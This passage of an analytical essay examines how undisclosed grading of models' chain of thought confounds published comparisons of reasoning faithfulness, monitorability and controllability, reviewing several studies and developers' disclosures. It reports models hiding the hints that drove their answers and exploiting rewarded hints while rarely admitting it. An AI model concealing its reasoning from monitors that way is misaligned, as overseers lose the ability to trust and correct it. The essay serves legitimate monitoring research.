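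Without such a model, the researcher can still narrow the range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines an effect as partially identified when the data are compatible with several values of it. The method, which owes much to the economist Charles Manski, is to start with the worst case and then add assumptions. In the example, the unknown is the score a large unexposed model would have received. It could be anything from 0 to 100, so the effect of scale among unexposed models lies between −80 and +20. That range is half as wide as the −100 to +100 that was possible before anyone ran the test, but it includes zero, as worst-case ranges often do.

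*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends that researchers report how much each added assumption shrinks the range, so readers can see which assumptions produce the conclusion.

| What the researcher assumes about exposure | Possible score of a large unexposed model | Possible effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | −80 to +20 |
| It did not raise scores | 50 to 100 | −30 to +20 |
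| It changed scores by between −40 and 0 points | 50 to 90 | −30 to +10 |

Even from the last row, the researcher can't tell whether scale raises or lowers the score, and the row's assumptions are open to challenge. Some rewards computed from the reasoning raise monitorability, so a cautious researcher might assume that exposure could have added up to 20 points, which widens the range to between −50 and +10. The limit of 40 points also needs justification, because heavy pressure in Baker and colleagues' experiment cut the monitor's recall by far more than that.

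A researcher can also ask how strong the effect of exposure would have to be to explain the whole gap. If all the large models and none of the small ones were exposed, exposure would need to lower scores by 30 points. If 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones were exposed, it would need to lower them by 50, because the difference in exposure is only 60 percentage points and $-30 / 0.6 = -50$. Statisticians call formal versions of this calculation sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett's 2020 version, for instance, expresses the confounder's strength as the share of the remaining variation it would explain in the factor under study and in the outcome. The answer is useful when there is outside evidence to compare it with. Strong, deliberate penalties could plausibly lower scores by 50 points on a test of the penalised behaviour, whereas accidental exposure with a barely measurable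 effect on reward probably couldn't.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data would not show how to divide the gap between $b$ and $g$. With 500 scored answers from each size of model, the 30-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 50,000 from each, the margin is about 0.6 points. The researcher would then have a very precise estimate of $b + g$, but the range for the effect of scale would remain −30 to +10.

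*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) quotes the economist Koopmans, who distinguished problems caused by finite samples from problems of identification, where "inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect". Margins of error reflect only the first kind, so a study can report tiny margins and still attribute a result to the wrong cause.

More models from the same developers don't help either, if each developer keeps the same habits. In the example, ten more small models from the first developer and ten more large ones from the second would fill the same two cells of the table and leave the other two empty. They would also be less independent than they look, because each developer may have decided once how to use its graders for all its models. A researcher can account for this by computing margins of error that treat each model family as a single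 group, but this does not reduce the bias.

Comparing large and small models from one developer would come much closer to isolating the effect of scale if the developer had trained them all with the same graders to the same extent. But an outsider can't safely assume that exposure was equal, because OpenAI's accidental grading affected several models, and only part of the training of each.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which some hidden feature of users affects both which language model they choose and how well the result turns out. Under the paper's assumptions, outcome data from an experiment and simulated outputs from the models the user didn't choose are enough to identify how good each model is. Logs of users' own choices don't help identify this, but they can make the estimate more precise afterwards. A large collection of released models is in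 much the same position as those logs, and could become very useful once someone has measured the effect of exposure in another way.

### Why training labels and model families do not stand in for exposure

A researcher who can't observe exposure might add an observable variable to the regression, such as the training method or the model family. This can reduce the bias, but any difference in exposure between large and small models with the same label still biases the estimate.

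Labels for training methods are poor substitutes for information about exposure because they name the algorithm but not what the graders could read. The label "RL" (reinforcement learning) covers both a model rewarded only for correct answers and a model penalised for every admission in its reasoning. DeepSeek used "GRPO" (group relative policy optimization) both with a grader that received the reasoning and with one that didn't. In Young's table, the models with the highest and lowest faithfulness scores are both labelled "RL".

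Model family has the opposite problem of covering too much. Families differ in architecture, but also in data, graders, warm start and the habits of the team that built them. A gap between two families may be real, but architecture is only one of the differences that could explain it.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found this problem in capability benchmarks, using 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The hidden variable was how much each developer had trained its model on tasks resembling the test, such as multiple-choice questions. This practice is legitimate, but developers rarely report how much of it they do. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and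 by about 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the researchers trained every model on the same large set of practice questions and tested them again, the newer models no longer had an advantage.

The adjustment also changed the comparisons between families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models looked no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Models trained on both English and Chinese had also beaten those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K for the same computation, and the adjustment removed this gap too. Without it, a reader could have concluded that Chinese text makes a model better at maths.

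To check that practice could produce such gaps, the team trained copies of the older models on practice questions and compared them with the originals. The resulting gap was much like the one between new and old models, and it disappeared after both sets got further practice. The adjustment worked less well on two harder benchmarks, MMLU Pro and the top level of MATH, where the gap shrank by only 19% and 33%, perhaps because the practice questions were less like those in the tests.

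A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), recommends this adjustment as a standard part of benchmarking. It doesn't carry over easily to exposure, because it relies on saturation, meaning that after enough practice it no longer matters how much a model had before. The equivalent here would be to put every model through the same heavy grading of its reasoning and then compare them. Nobody has shown that the effect of exposure saturates, and the comparison would describe the models after that grading, while people want to know about the models they use.

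*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 had published results on public tests without adequately reporting how much of the test material was in the training data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) generated its own training data so that it could vary one feature of an artificial language while controlling the others. This removed an odd dip in the learning curve that had appeared when it only sorted existing data by that feature. The paper warns that the same problem affects any study that compares architectures or describes how performance changes with scale.

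### When the architecture leads the developer to grade the reasoning

So far, this section has treated architecture and exposure as separate choices by the same developer, but architecture can also lead to exposure. Suppose a new architecture tends to switch languages in the middle of its reasoning, and the developer dislikes this and adds a grader that reads the reasoning and penalises the switching. The causal graph now has an arrow from architecture to exposure, which makes exposure a mediator, a step on the path by which one thing affects another.

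In this case "the effect of architecture" has more than one meaning. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect as what a controlled experiment would measure if it set the cause and let everything downstream change in response. The direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds the intermediate steps fixed. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A doctor needs the total effect to decide whether the drug benefits people who behave as they do now, but needs the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin to decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment.

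The same distinction applies to models. The invented scores below cover all four combinations of architecture and exposure, but only two of those combinations exist, because the developer in this example always grades the new architecture's reasoning and never the old one's.

| | Unexposed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 80 | 70 (never built) |
| New architecture | 75 (never built) | 55 |

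The total effect of switching to the new architecture is −25 points. If the developer switched but kept graders away from the reasoning, the loss would be only 5 points, which is the direct effect. If both architectures were graded, the direct effect would be −15. It is larger with grading because grading causes a greater loss in the new architecture than in the old one. For the same reason, the separate effects don't add up to the total. Keeping the old architecture but grading it as if it were the new one would cause a loss of 10 points, which together with the direct loss of 5 makes 15 points rather than 25.

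Which figure matters depends on the decision. The total effect of −25 is the right one for forecasting how monitorable models will be if the industry adopts the new architecture and otherwise continues as it does now. A developer that could leave the reasoning ungraded needs the direct effect of −5, and would be badly misled by the total effect.

Regression can't show whether exposure is a confounder or a mediator, because the algebra is the same for both. The product $\gamma\delta$ is a bias in the first case and an indirect effect in the second. Omitting a mediator isn't a mistake if the aim is to estimate the total effect, as *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) demonstrates with simulated data. To know which case applies, a researcher has to know why the developer began grading the reasoning, which can't be inferred from the scores. Developers probably have mixed motives. If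 a company graded the reasoning partly because of the architecture and partly because of an unrelated policy, the plain comparison gives neither the total effect nor the direct one.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat their hidden variable, training on the test task, as a mediator in this sense. In their causal graph, a model's date influences how much its developer trained it on the test task, which influences its score. They estimate that this path accounts for about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, and that the direct effect of being newer is close to zero on both. They could separate the two effects because they could change the mediator, by training every model on the same task data.

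### Two objections

Many people read these comparisons only to pick a model, and they may not need to know what caused the differences. A hospital that wants to monitor an AI system can choose the model whose reasoning acknowledged more of the planted hints, whatever the cause. Undisclosed exposure doesn't weaken a descriptive claim such as "Model A scored higher than Model B on this test."

However, the claim covers only the model versions, kind of task, hints and monitor that were tested. In other settings, the reasons for the score begin to matter. A model that Guan and colleagues trained not to mention certain topics looked almost normal on 12 of their 13 evaluations, so a buyer who relied on any of those 12 would have missed the problem. Further training can also change a ranking. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their 56 models the same maths practice, the models moved by an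 average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Nobody has done the equivalent for faithfulness scores, but a hospital that plans to fine-tune its chosen model should probably test it again afterwards. Advice to prefer a type of model, such as small models or those with a certain architecture, is again a causal claim, because the next model of that type may have had different graders.

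The other objection is that a pattern found across many developers is unlikely to come from one company's training, so the bias should average out. It does if exposure is unrelated to the factor under study. If every developer decided by coin toss whether graders could read each model's reasoning, $\delta$ would approach zero as the number of models grew, and the bias would shrink with it. In a small study, the bias might still be substantial. If four of six large models and two of six small ones happen to be exposed, and exposure lowers scores by 30 points, the large models will score 10 points lower on average even if scale has no effect.

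But developers don't choose at random which models' reasoning to check. They hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so they may well have settled on similar ways of using graders. If most of them check the reasoning of their large flagship models but not their small ones, the same bias will appear across companies, and its consistency will look like confirmation. Adding developers brings the estimate of $\delta$ closer to its true value for the industry, but there is no particular reason for that value to be zero.

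Agreement across developers would be much stronger evidence if the developers were known to differ in exposure. If scores fell with scale both at companies that grade the reasoning of all their models and at companies that never do, exposure would be a poor explanation for the decline. But most companies haven't published the information a researcher would need to sort them into those two groups.

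## Which published comparisons are affected, and what survives?

The damage undisclosed exposure does to a comparison depends on what else the models have in common. Two versions of one model share an architecture and a size, so those factors can't explain a difference in their results. The best-known studies include comparisons of this kind and comparisons between different companies' models, sometimes in the same paper.

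### Comparisons that hold the base model fixed

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same developers. When one of their cues, a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, changed a model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the remark's influence 59% of the time and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. The reasoning models from Google and Alibaba reached 68% and 47%, and no chat model exceeded 13%. The rates varied widely with the cue. R1 acknowledged a black square beside one option 25% of the time, and when the user only asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

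DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so they share an architecture, size and pretraining, and the 52-point gap between them must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. The other two gaps are harder to attribute because Alibaba's reasoning model has 32 billion parameters and its chat counterpart 72 billion, and Google has not published whether its two models share a base.

Chua and Evans suspected that graders were part of the reason. A chat model writes its reasoning as part of its response, so a reward model that scores the response scores the reasoning too. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mostly with rules that checked the final answer. But R1's harmlessness grader did read the reasoning, as Chua and Evans mention in a footnote, though they think this was a smaller part of its training. The two models therefore probably differ in how much their reasoning was graded during training,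 and R1 can't serve as an unexposed control.

Chua and Evans also tested this explanation. They had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead. For questions where a cue had changed a reasoning model's answer, they sampled ten more responses and chose two with the same answer, one that acknowledged the cue and one that didn't. GPT-4o rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it gave the higher rating to the response that didn't acknowledge the cue in 63% of pairs from the Google model and 71% from the Alibaba model. A program checking only the final answer would have scored both responses equally. Chua and Evans suggest that a grader isn't told the cue changed the answer, so it can treat an honest admission as a mistake. Choosing the shorter response also favoured the one that didn't acknowledge the cue, in 69% to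 82% of cases depending on the model.

This is decent evidence of the direction in which such a grader would push a model, but much weaker evidence of how hard any real grader pushed. The figures exclude ties, so a grader that tied on 60 pairs out of 100 and split the rest 28 to 12 would show a 70% preference for silence despite having no preference on most pairs. The responses also came from reasoning models, but the chat models' silence is what needs explaining. Reasoning models often write two to five times as much as chat models, which gives them more room to mention a cue. Chua and Evans partly dealt with this by requiring the response to describe the cue's effect on the answer, and the reasoning models kept their advantage on most cues after a correction for false positives.

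Another result from the same paper may be more useful. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's reasoning traces, without any reinforcement learning for reasoning. This version acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while Meta's original chat version, with the same architecture and size, almost never did. Changes to training alone can therefore raise the acknowledgment rate substantially, and we can conclude this without knowing either model's training exposure. It remains unknown how much of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from graders reading the reasoning.

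In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic held even more factors constant. They took an early snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave it increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only outcomes. Faithfulness on hint tests first rose from its starting level, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

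Every point in this series comes from the same model, so differences in earlier exposure can't explain the rise or the plateau. Earlier exposure could still have lowered the plateau, if graders had already trained the snapshot not to mention hints. The conclusion that more outcome training stopped helping this model is sound, but one model with an incompletely documented history can't support a general ceiling of 28% for outcome-based training.

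The same team also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. This result also survives, because it shows what a particular reward did to a particular model. Anthropic's team acknowledges that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, so the result concerns what models tend to write in their reasoning, not what they need to write to reach an answer.

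### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the hint test

Most people who cite the Anthropic study cite a comparison between companies. Averaged over all the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic concluded that reasoning models very often hide what determined their answers. That conclusion doesn't require knowing either model's training exposure, because both models left out most of the hints that had changed their answers.

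The 14-point gap between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to interpret. DeepSeek has published a good deal about which graders read R1's reasoning, but Anthropic has published less about Claude's. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warns that training on human feedback could lead a model to hide undesirable reasoning, even if the reward never applied to the reasoning directly. The warning is about language models in general and leaves open whether this model's reasoning was rewarded directly. The card also describes how Anthropic scored Claude's "responses" for refusals, policy violations and helpfulness, but "responses" could include the reasoning or leave it out. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) states that the company did not apply its standard character training to the model's thought process, which rules out one source of pressure on the reasoning but not the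 others.

Even the direction of the gap depends on the hint. For prompts claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%, which reverses the overall ranking. R1's harmlessness grader may have marked down reasoning that discussed using stolen answers, though no experiment supports this. The average over hints is also unreliable, because a different mix of hints could change Claude's average a lot. In the system card's tests on MMLU questions, Claude scored 0.67 when the hint was a suggestion from a person and 0.00 when it was grading code that gave away the answer.

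R1's scores also differ widely between studies. Anthropic measured 39%, Chua and Evans measured 59% for the professor cue, and Young measured 74.8%. Young attributes the 36-point difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Another possible reason is that Anthropic mixed right and wrong hints, while Young used only wrong ones. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Whatever the reason, the difference between Anthropic's and Young's scores for R1 is more than twice the gap between R1 and Claude. Combining scores from different studies into one ranking would therefore be a mistake even if every developer had disclosed its models' training exposure.

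### Twelve open-weight models

Young's March 2026 study avoids that problem by giving every model the same questions and hints. It covers 12 models from 9 families, with 5,976 runs without hints and 35,856 with them. Faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young concludes from these results that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than parameter count does.

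The data don't really support that conclusion, though it would appeal to anyone worried about exposure because it emphasizes training. The table below shows how much of the variation between models each factor explains, based on Young's published sizes, labels and scores. With only twelve models, a factor with many categories will explain a lot by chance, so the last column shows how much each factor would explain on average if the scores were shuffled randomly among the models.

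| Factor | Variation explained | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (11 models) | 7% | 10% |
| Total parameters (11 models) | 55% | 10% |
| Training label (5 labels) | 12% | 36% |
| Family (9 families) | 78% | 73% |

Family explains hardly more of the real scores than it would of shuffled ones. Its fit looks excellent because six of the nine families contain a single model, and a label that applies to one model always fits it perfectly. The training labels, which are combinations of abbreviations such as "RL", "GRPO" and "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), fit the real scores worse than they would fit shuffled ones. The six models labelled only "RL" average 69.9%, against 67.5% for the other six. Training may well matter a great deal, but its effect can't be measured with these labels.

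The finding about size depends on whether one counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Six of the models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each word, and Young's regression used that fraction. ByteDance hasn't disclosed the size of Seed-1.6-Flash, which leaves eleven models to compare. The fitted line rises by about 8 points per tenfold increase in active parameters, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the data are compatible with a large effect of size or none. The pattern is much clearer when all parameters are counted. The five models with more than 100 billion average 79.6%, and the six with 32 billion or fewer average 64.4%.

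It would be just as wrong to conclude from this that bigger models are more faithful, because the comparison can't separate size from architecture. All five large models are mixtures of experts, but only one of the small ones is. Four companies made the five large models, and if those companies use graders differently from the makers of the small ones, the bias formula applies in full.

Some of the paired comparisons hold up better. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and size can't explain the gap because both have 32 billion parameters, all of them active. Young also notes that the newer model scored higher in both the DeepSeek pair (89.9% against 74.8%) and the Qwen pair (68.3% against 56.3%), and credits refinements in training. That may be right, but those refinements could include a change in what graders read or rewarded.

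Young's limitations section lists five problems: the classifier may miss indirect acknowledgments, outside providers served the models, the questions were all multiple-choice, some MMLU answers are wrong, and 498 questions may be too few for fine-grained comparisons. The section doesn't mention exposure in training, although the paper recommends choosing models for monitored uses by their faithfulness scores. That advice is reasonable for these particular models if the buyer checks the scores for the types of hint that matter in the intended use. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two recommended models, scored 84.9% overall but only 16.7% when the hint was a claim about its own earlier answer.

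Comparisons within each model are more robust. Using a rough keyword search, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The same model, with the same training, produced both texts, so differences between developers can't create the gap. A monitor plainly gains a lot by reading the reasoning. Young describes the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also reflect graders that penalised mentions of the hint in the output, or a habit of answering multiple-choice questions briefly.

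The choice of classifier and the use of summarized reasoning also confound these comparisons, and either can produce a gap of ten points or more without any difference in training. Young's two classifiers differed by 12.9 points overall. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first when the classifier changes, although the paper describes the rankings as stable. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scores higher than the 7-billion one with one classifier (81.0% to 56.9%) and lower with the other (71.9% to 80.2%). Some companies also show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a hint that the original mentioned. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning but introduced summaries with Claude 4, and commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* disagreed about how often users of the latest models see the original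 text.

### The widest gap: who can control their reasoning

CoT-Control, the controllability test that OpenAI announced in March 2026, produced a far larger difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities used it to measure how often 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, R1 complied 0.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36.1%. Most of the models complied less than 10% of the time, though they followed similar instructions about their final outputs 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. OpenAI's summary gives a maximum of 15.4%, but that figure covers only current frontier models, so it excludes the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

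The main conclusion, that reasoning models of that time were much worse at controlling their reasoning than their outputs, holds even if we don't know the models' training exposure, because it rests on comparing two measurements of the same model. It also held for models from several developers. The Decoder describes one failure in which GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times.

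The study also found that larger models scored higher within two open-weight families, although the effect tapered off and exposure may have differed even within a family. Scores were lower with longer reasoning and, in one fully open model, with more reinforcement learning.

Nobody has established why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high. Later Claude models scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, controlled its reasoning 2.7% of the time and its output 61.9% of the time. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors offered two possible explanations, calling both hypotheses. The later models may have had more reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, or Anthropic may have put training pressure on the reasoning of its earlier models and then stopped.

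#### Pressure on the reasoning

Commenters in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* also believe that Anthropic applied some pressure to the reasoning of models before the 4.5 series, and that it trained later models on text from those earlier ones. The firmest public fact about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still that Anthropic did not apply its character training to the thought process. This is compatible with the author's guess, because other graders could have read the reasoning, but it doesn't support it.

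R1 had the lowest controllability score of the thirteen models, even though the pressure on its reasoning is the best documented. This does not fit easily with the view that pressure generally makes reasoning controllable. DeepSeek rewarded both the language and the harmlessness of R1's reasoning, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes. The language reward probably had an effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a smaller model, language mixing got steadily worse without the reward. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, though coding performance fell slightly.

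This shows that pressure does not always raise controllability, but the guess about Claude could still be right, because the kind of grader matters. DeepSeek's language reward trained R1 to keep one fixed habit, not to follow whatever instruction a user gives. A grader that checks whether responses follow the user's instructions could train a model to follow them in its reasoning, if it also scored the reasoning. DeepSeek's helpfulness grader, the one most likely to check instruction-following, scored only the final summary. If Anthropic's equivalent scored the whole transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have learned to apply instructions to its reasoning while R1 did not. This is conjecture, but Anthropic could check its training records to see whether its grader scored the whole transcript.

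#### Less reinforcement learning

The other guess, that more reinforcement learning lowers controllability, has some experimental support: a small OLMo model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on maths problems. It would also explain the drop between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors. But Anthropic hasn't published how much reinforcement learning each model received, and it may have changed both the amount of training and the pressure it put on the reasoning over the same period. More training and less pressure would each lower the score, so outsiders can't tell which caused the drop.

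Summarising could account for part of the decline if the researchers saw only summaries of some later models' reasoning. A summary would often break an instruction to write in capitals or to end each sentence with a certain word, even if the original reasoning had obeyed it.

#### Weak separation of reasoning from output

Another participant in the discussion suggested that Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output. Such a model might follow instructions in both places. It would also be more prone to spillover, if the commenter on *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* was right. The participant added that spillover could instead be what weakens the distinction.

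Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows 61.9% of instructions about its output but 2.7% of those about its reasoning, so it treats the two very differently, at least when following instructions. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea that training leaves reasoning and output weakly separated. Weak separation could still explain the older model's score, or it could show up in other ways, such as the tone of the reasoning or what the model tends to leave out.

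#### A fixed way of starting

Part of the gap may come from how models open their reasoning and have little to do with control. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that some open-weight models begin their reasoning with the same stock phrase almost every time. When told to write in capitals, such a model breaks the instruction at the first word and then continues as it started. When the researchers supplied a suitable opening or banned the usual one, the models complied much more often. A developer that warm-started its model on traces with more varied openings might therefore get a higher controllability score without grading any reasoning.

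Van Deventer and colleagues also found that monitorability varied with the kind of control a model had over its reasoning. Models that were good at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor, while models that were good at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. A buyer therefore can't tell from a single average of 36.1% whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was less trustworthy than R1's, and neither model did well on the hint test.

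#### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made a related guess about a different quantity, how much of their reasoning models write down at all. In an appendix to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against it. Greenblatt doesn't think the accidental exposure that Anthropic has reported is the main cause, and considers it more likely that the models don't separate their thinking strongly from their output and sometimes think in the output, where graders read it. Another possible cause is that the warm-start data contains examples in which a model clearly reasoned about something without writing it down.

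Greenblatt expects the effect to be mostly on propensity rather than necessity. If so, hint tests would exaggerate the difference between the two companies' models.

This is an informed guess, and Greenblatt presents it as one. The appendix cites no experiment that compares the two companies' models while varying only how well they separate reasoning from output. The comparison is also weaker now, because OpenAI has since reported that it accidentally graded reasoning too, whereas the post had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure.

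## What have developers disclosed, and can they measure the effect themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that they let graders read some of their models' reasoning during training, usually by accident. Several of these reports came out only after outsiders had published tests of the models. In the table, "episode", "sample" and "trajectory" each mean one attempt at a task during training.

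| Model | Could graders read the reasoning? | Share of episodes | Where in training | Intended? | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | not stated by Redwood | not stated by Redwood | unclear | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | yes | under 0.01% | near the end | no | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger error | yes | not stated in April; 0.2% in August | not stated | no | April 2026 |
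| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | not stated | not stated | no | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | yes | about 8% in April; 5.1% in August | computer use, office tasks, some science and maths | no | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 1.4% | not stated with the figure | no | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 0.27% | not stated with the figure | no | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | yes | 2.7% | not stated with the figure | no | August 2026 |
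| Several OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | yes | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking | part of reinforcement learning | no | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | no, according to OpenAI | none | none | does not apply | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's and xAI's models | not stated as of autumn 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated | no statement |

### Anthropic's reports

Redwood Research reports that in the earliest and least clear case, graders had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. Redwood thanks Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for clarifying the matter. The exposure seems to have been neither entirely a mistake nor entirely a policy. Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot report on Opus 4's sabotage risk on 26 October 2025, and METR dated its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage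 Risk Report* (2025) two days later.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let graders read some of the model's reasoning. Redwood puts the affected share at under 0.01% of samples, but those samples came near the end of training, which Redwood considers particularly influential.

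On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A fault in some training environments had passed the model's reasoning to the code that computed the reward. It affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the update did not give the share of episodes affected for either model.

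Much of this exposure may have put no pressure on the reasoning. For example, a program that checks the totals in a spreadsheet would probably ignore any accompanying reasoning. But in some cases preference models supplied the reward, and Anthropic accepts that the fault would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought. A preference model might well give a lower score to a transcript whose reasoning includes a plan to cut corners, even on an office task. The update doesn't break down the 8% by type of grader.

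Anthropic revised its figures in a new *Risk Report* (2026) in August, which Axios covered on the 14th in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the estimates for six models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes them as lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%, perhaps because the August estimates count only leaked episodes "that were trained on", which may exclude some attempts that never changed the model.

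Anthropic also wrote that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Opus 4.8, at 0.27%, would miss that target. The error described in the Opus 4.6 system card would fall well below it, even though it occurred near the end of training. The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026, so its estimates don't include models trained later.

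Two admissions in the April update have had less attention than the 8%. First, some of the supervised training data came from earlier models' transcripts, which Anthropic had selected with filters that could read the reasoning. Second, each model learns early in training from transcripts of older ones, and Anthropic traced this sequence back to models that "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". The second admission makes it more plausible that Anthropic once put pressure on reasoning and later stopped, which is one of the guesses about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high controllability score. But Anthropic doesn't name the models, and the admission doesn't establish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of them.

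### OpenAI and the other developers

In a May 2026 report, OpenAI named several affected models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. According to Redwood Research, language models used as graders could see the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects training on the chain of thought and applying it to past training runs.

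In an earlier assurance, given for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI stated that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. This rules out one kind of pressure but not exposure, because a developer could truthfully say the same about a model whose graders read all its reasoning, as long as the developer had not set out to reward concealment.

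Anthropic's statements have been uneven too. It addressed the question for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but omitted it from the Opus 4.5 system card. Google DeepMind and xAI had published nothing on the subject by autumn 2025. DeepSeek and MiniMax said they deliberately trained with graders that acted on the reasoning, so outsiders studying those models can examine an intended design rather than a report of an error.

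A developer's silence is not evidence that a model's reasoning was unexposed. Suppose exposure lowers scores from 80 to 50, and a researcher compares models with disclosed exposure to models whose developers have said nothing. If half the models in the second group were exposed, that group will average 65, and the researcher will estimate the effect at 15 points instead of 30. Companies that search their records and publish what they find will also look worse than companies that never search.

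### What late disclosure does to earlier research

OpenAI and its university partners published their controllability study in March 2026, about two months before OpenAI reported the accidental grading. The models tested included GPT-5.2, which falls within the range OpenAI later named. OpenAI releases several versions under one number, so a reader would have to match the exact version before concluding that graders had read its reasoning.

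Outside reviewers with special access faced the same problem. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and published its review on 12 March, 26 days before Anthropic disclosed the larger error.

On the public record, Opus 4.6's exposure was under 0.01% in February, unknown in April and 0.2% in August, more than twenty times the February figure. Even specialists have found the record hard to follow. Redwood's review of OpenAI's report gives 8% for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's update gave that figure only for Mythos Preview.

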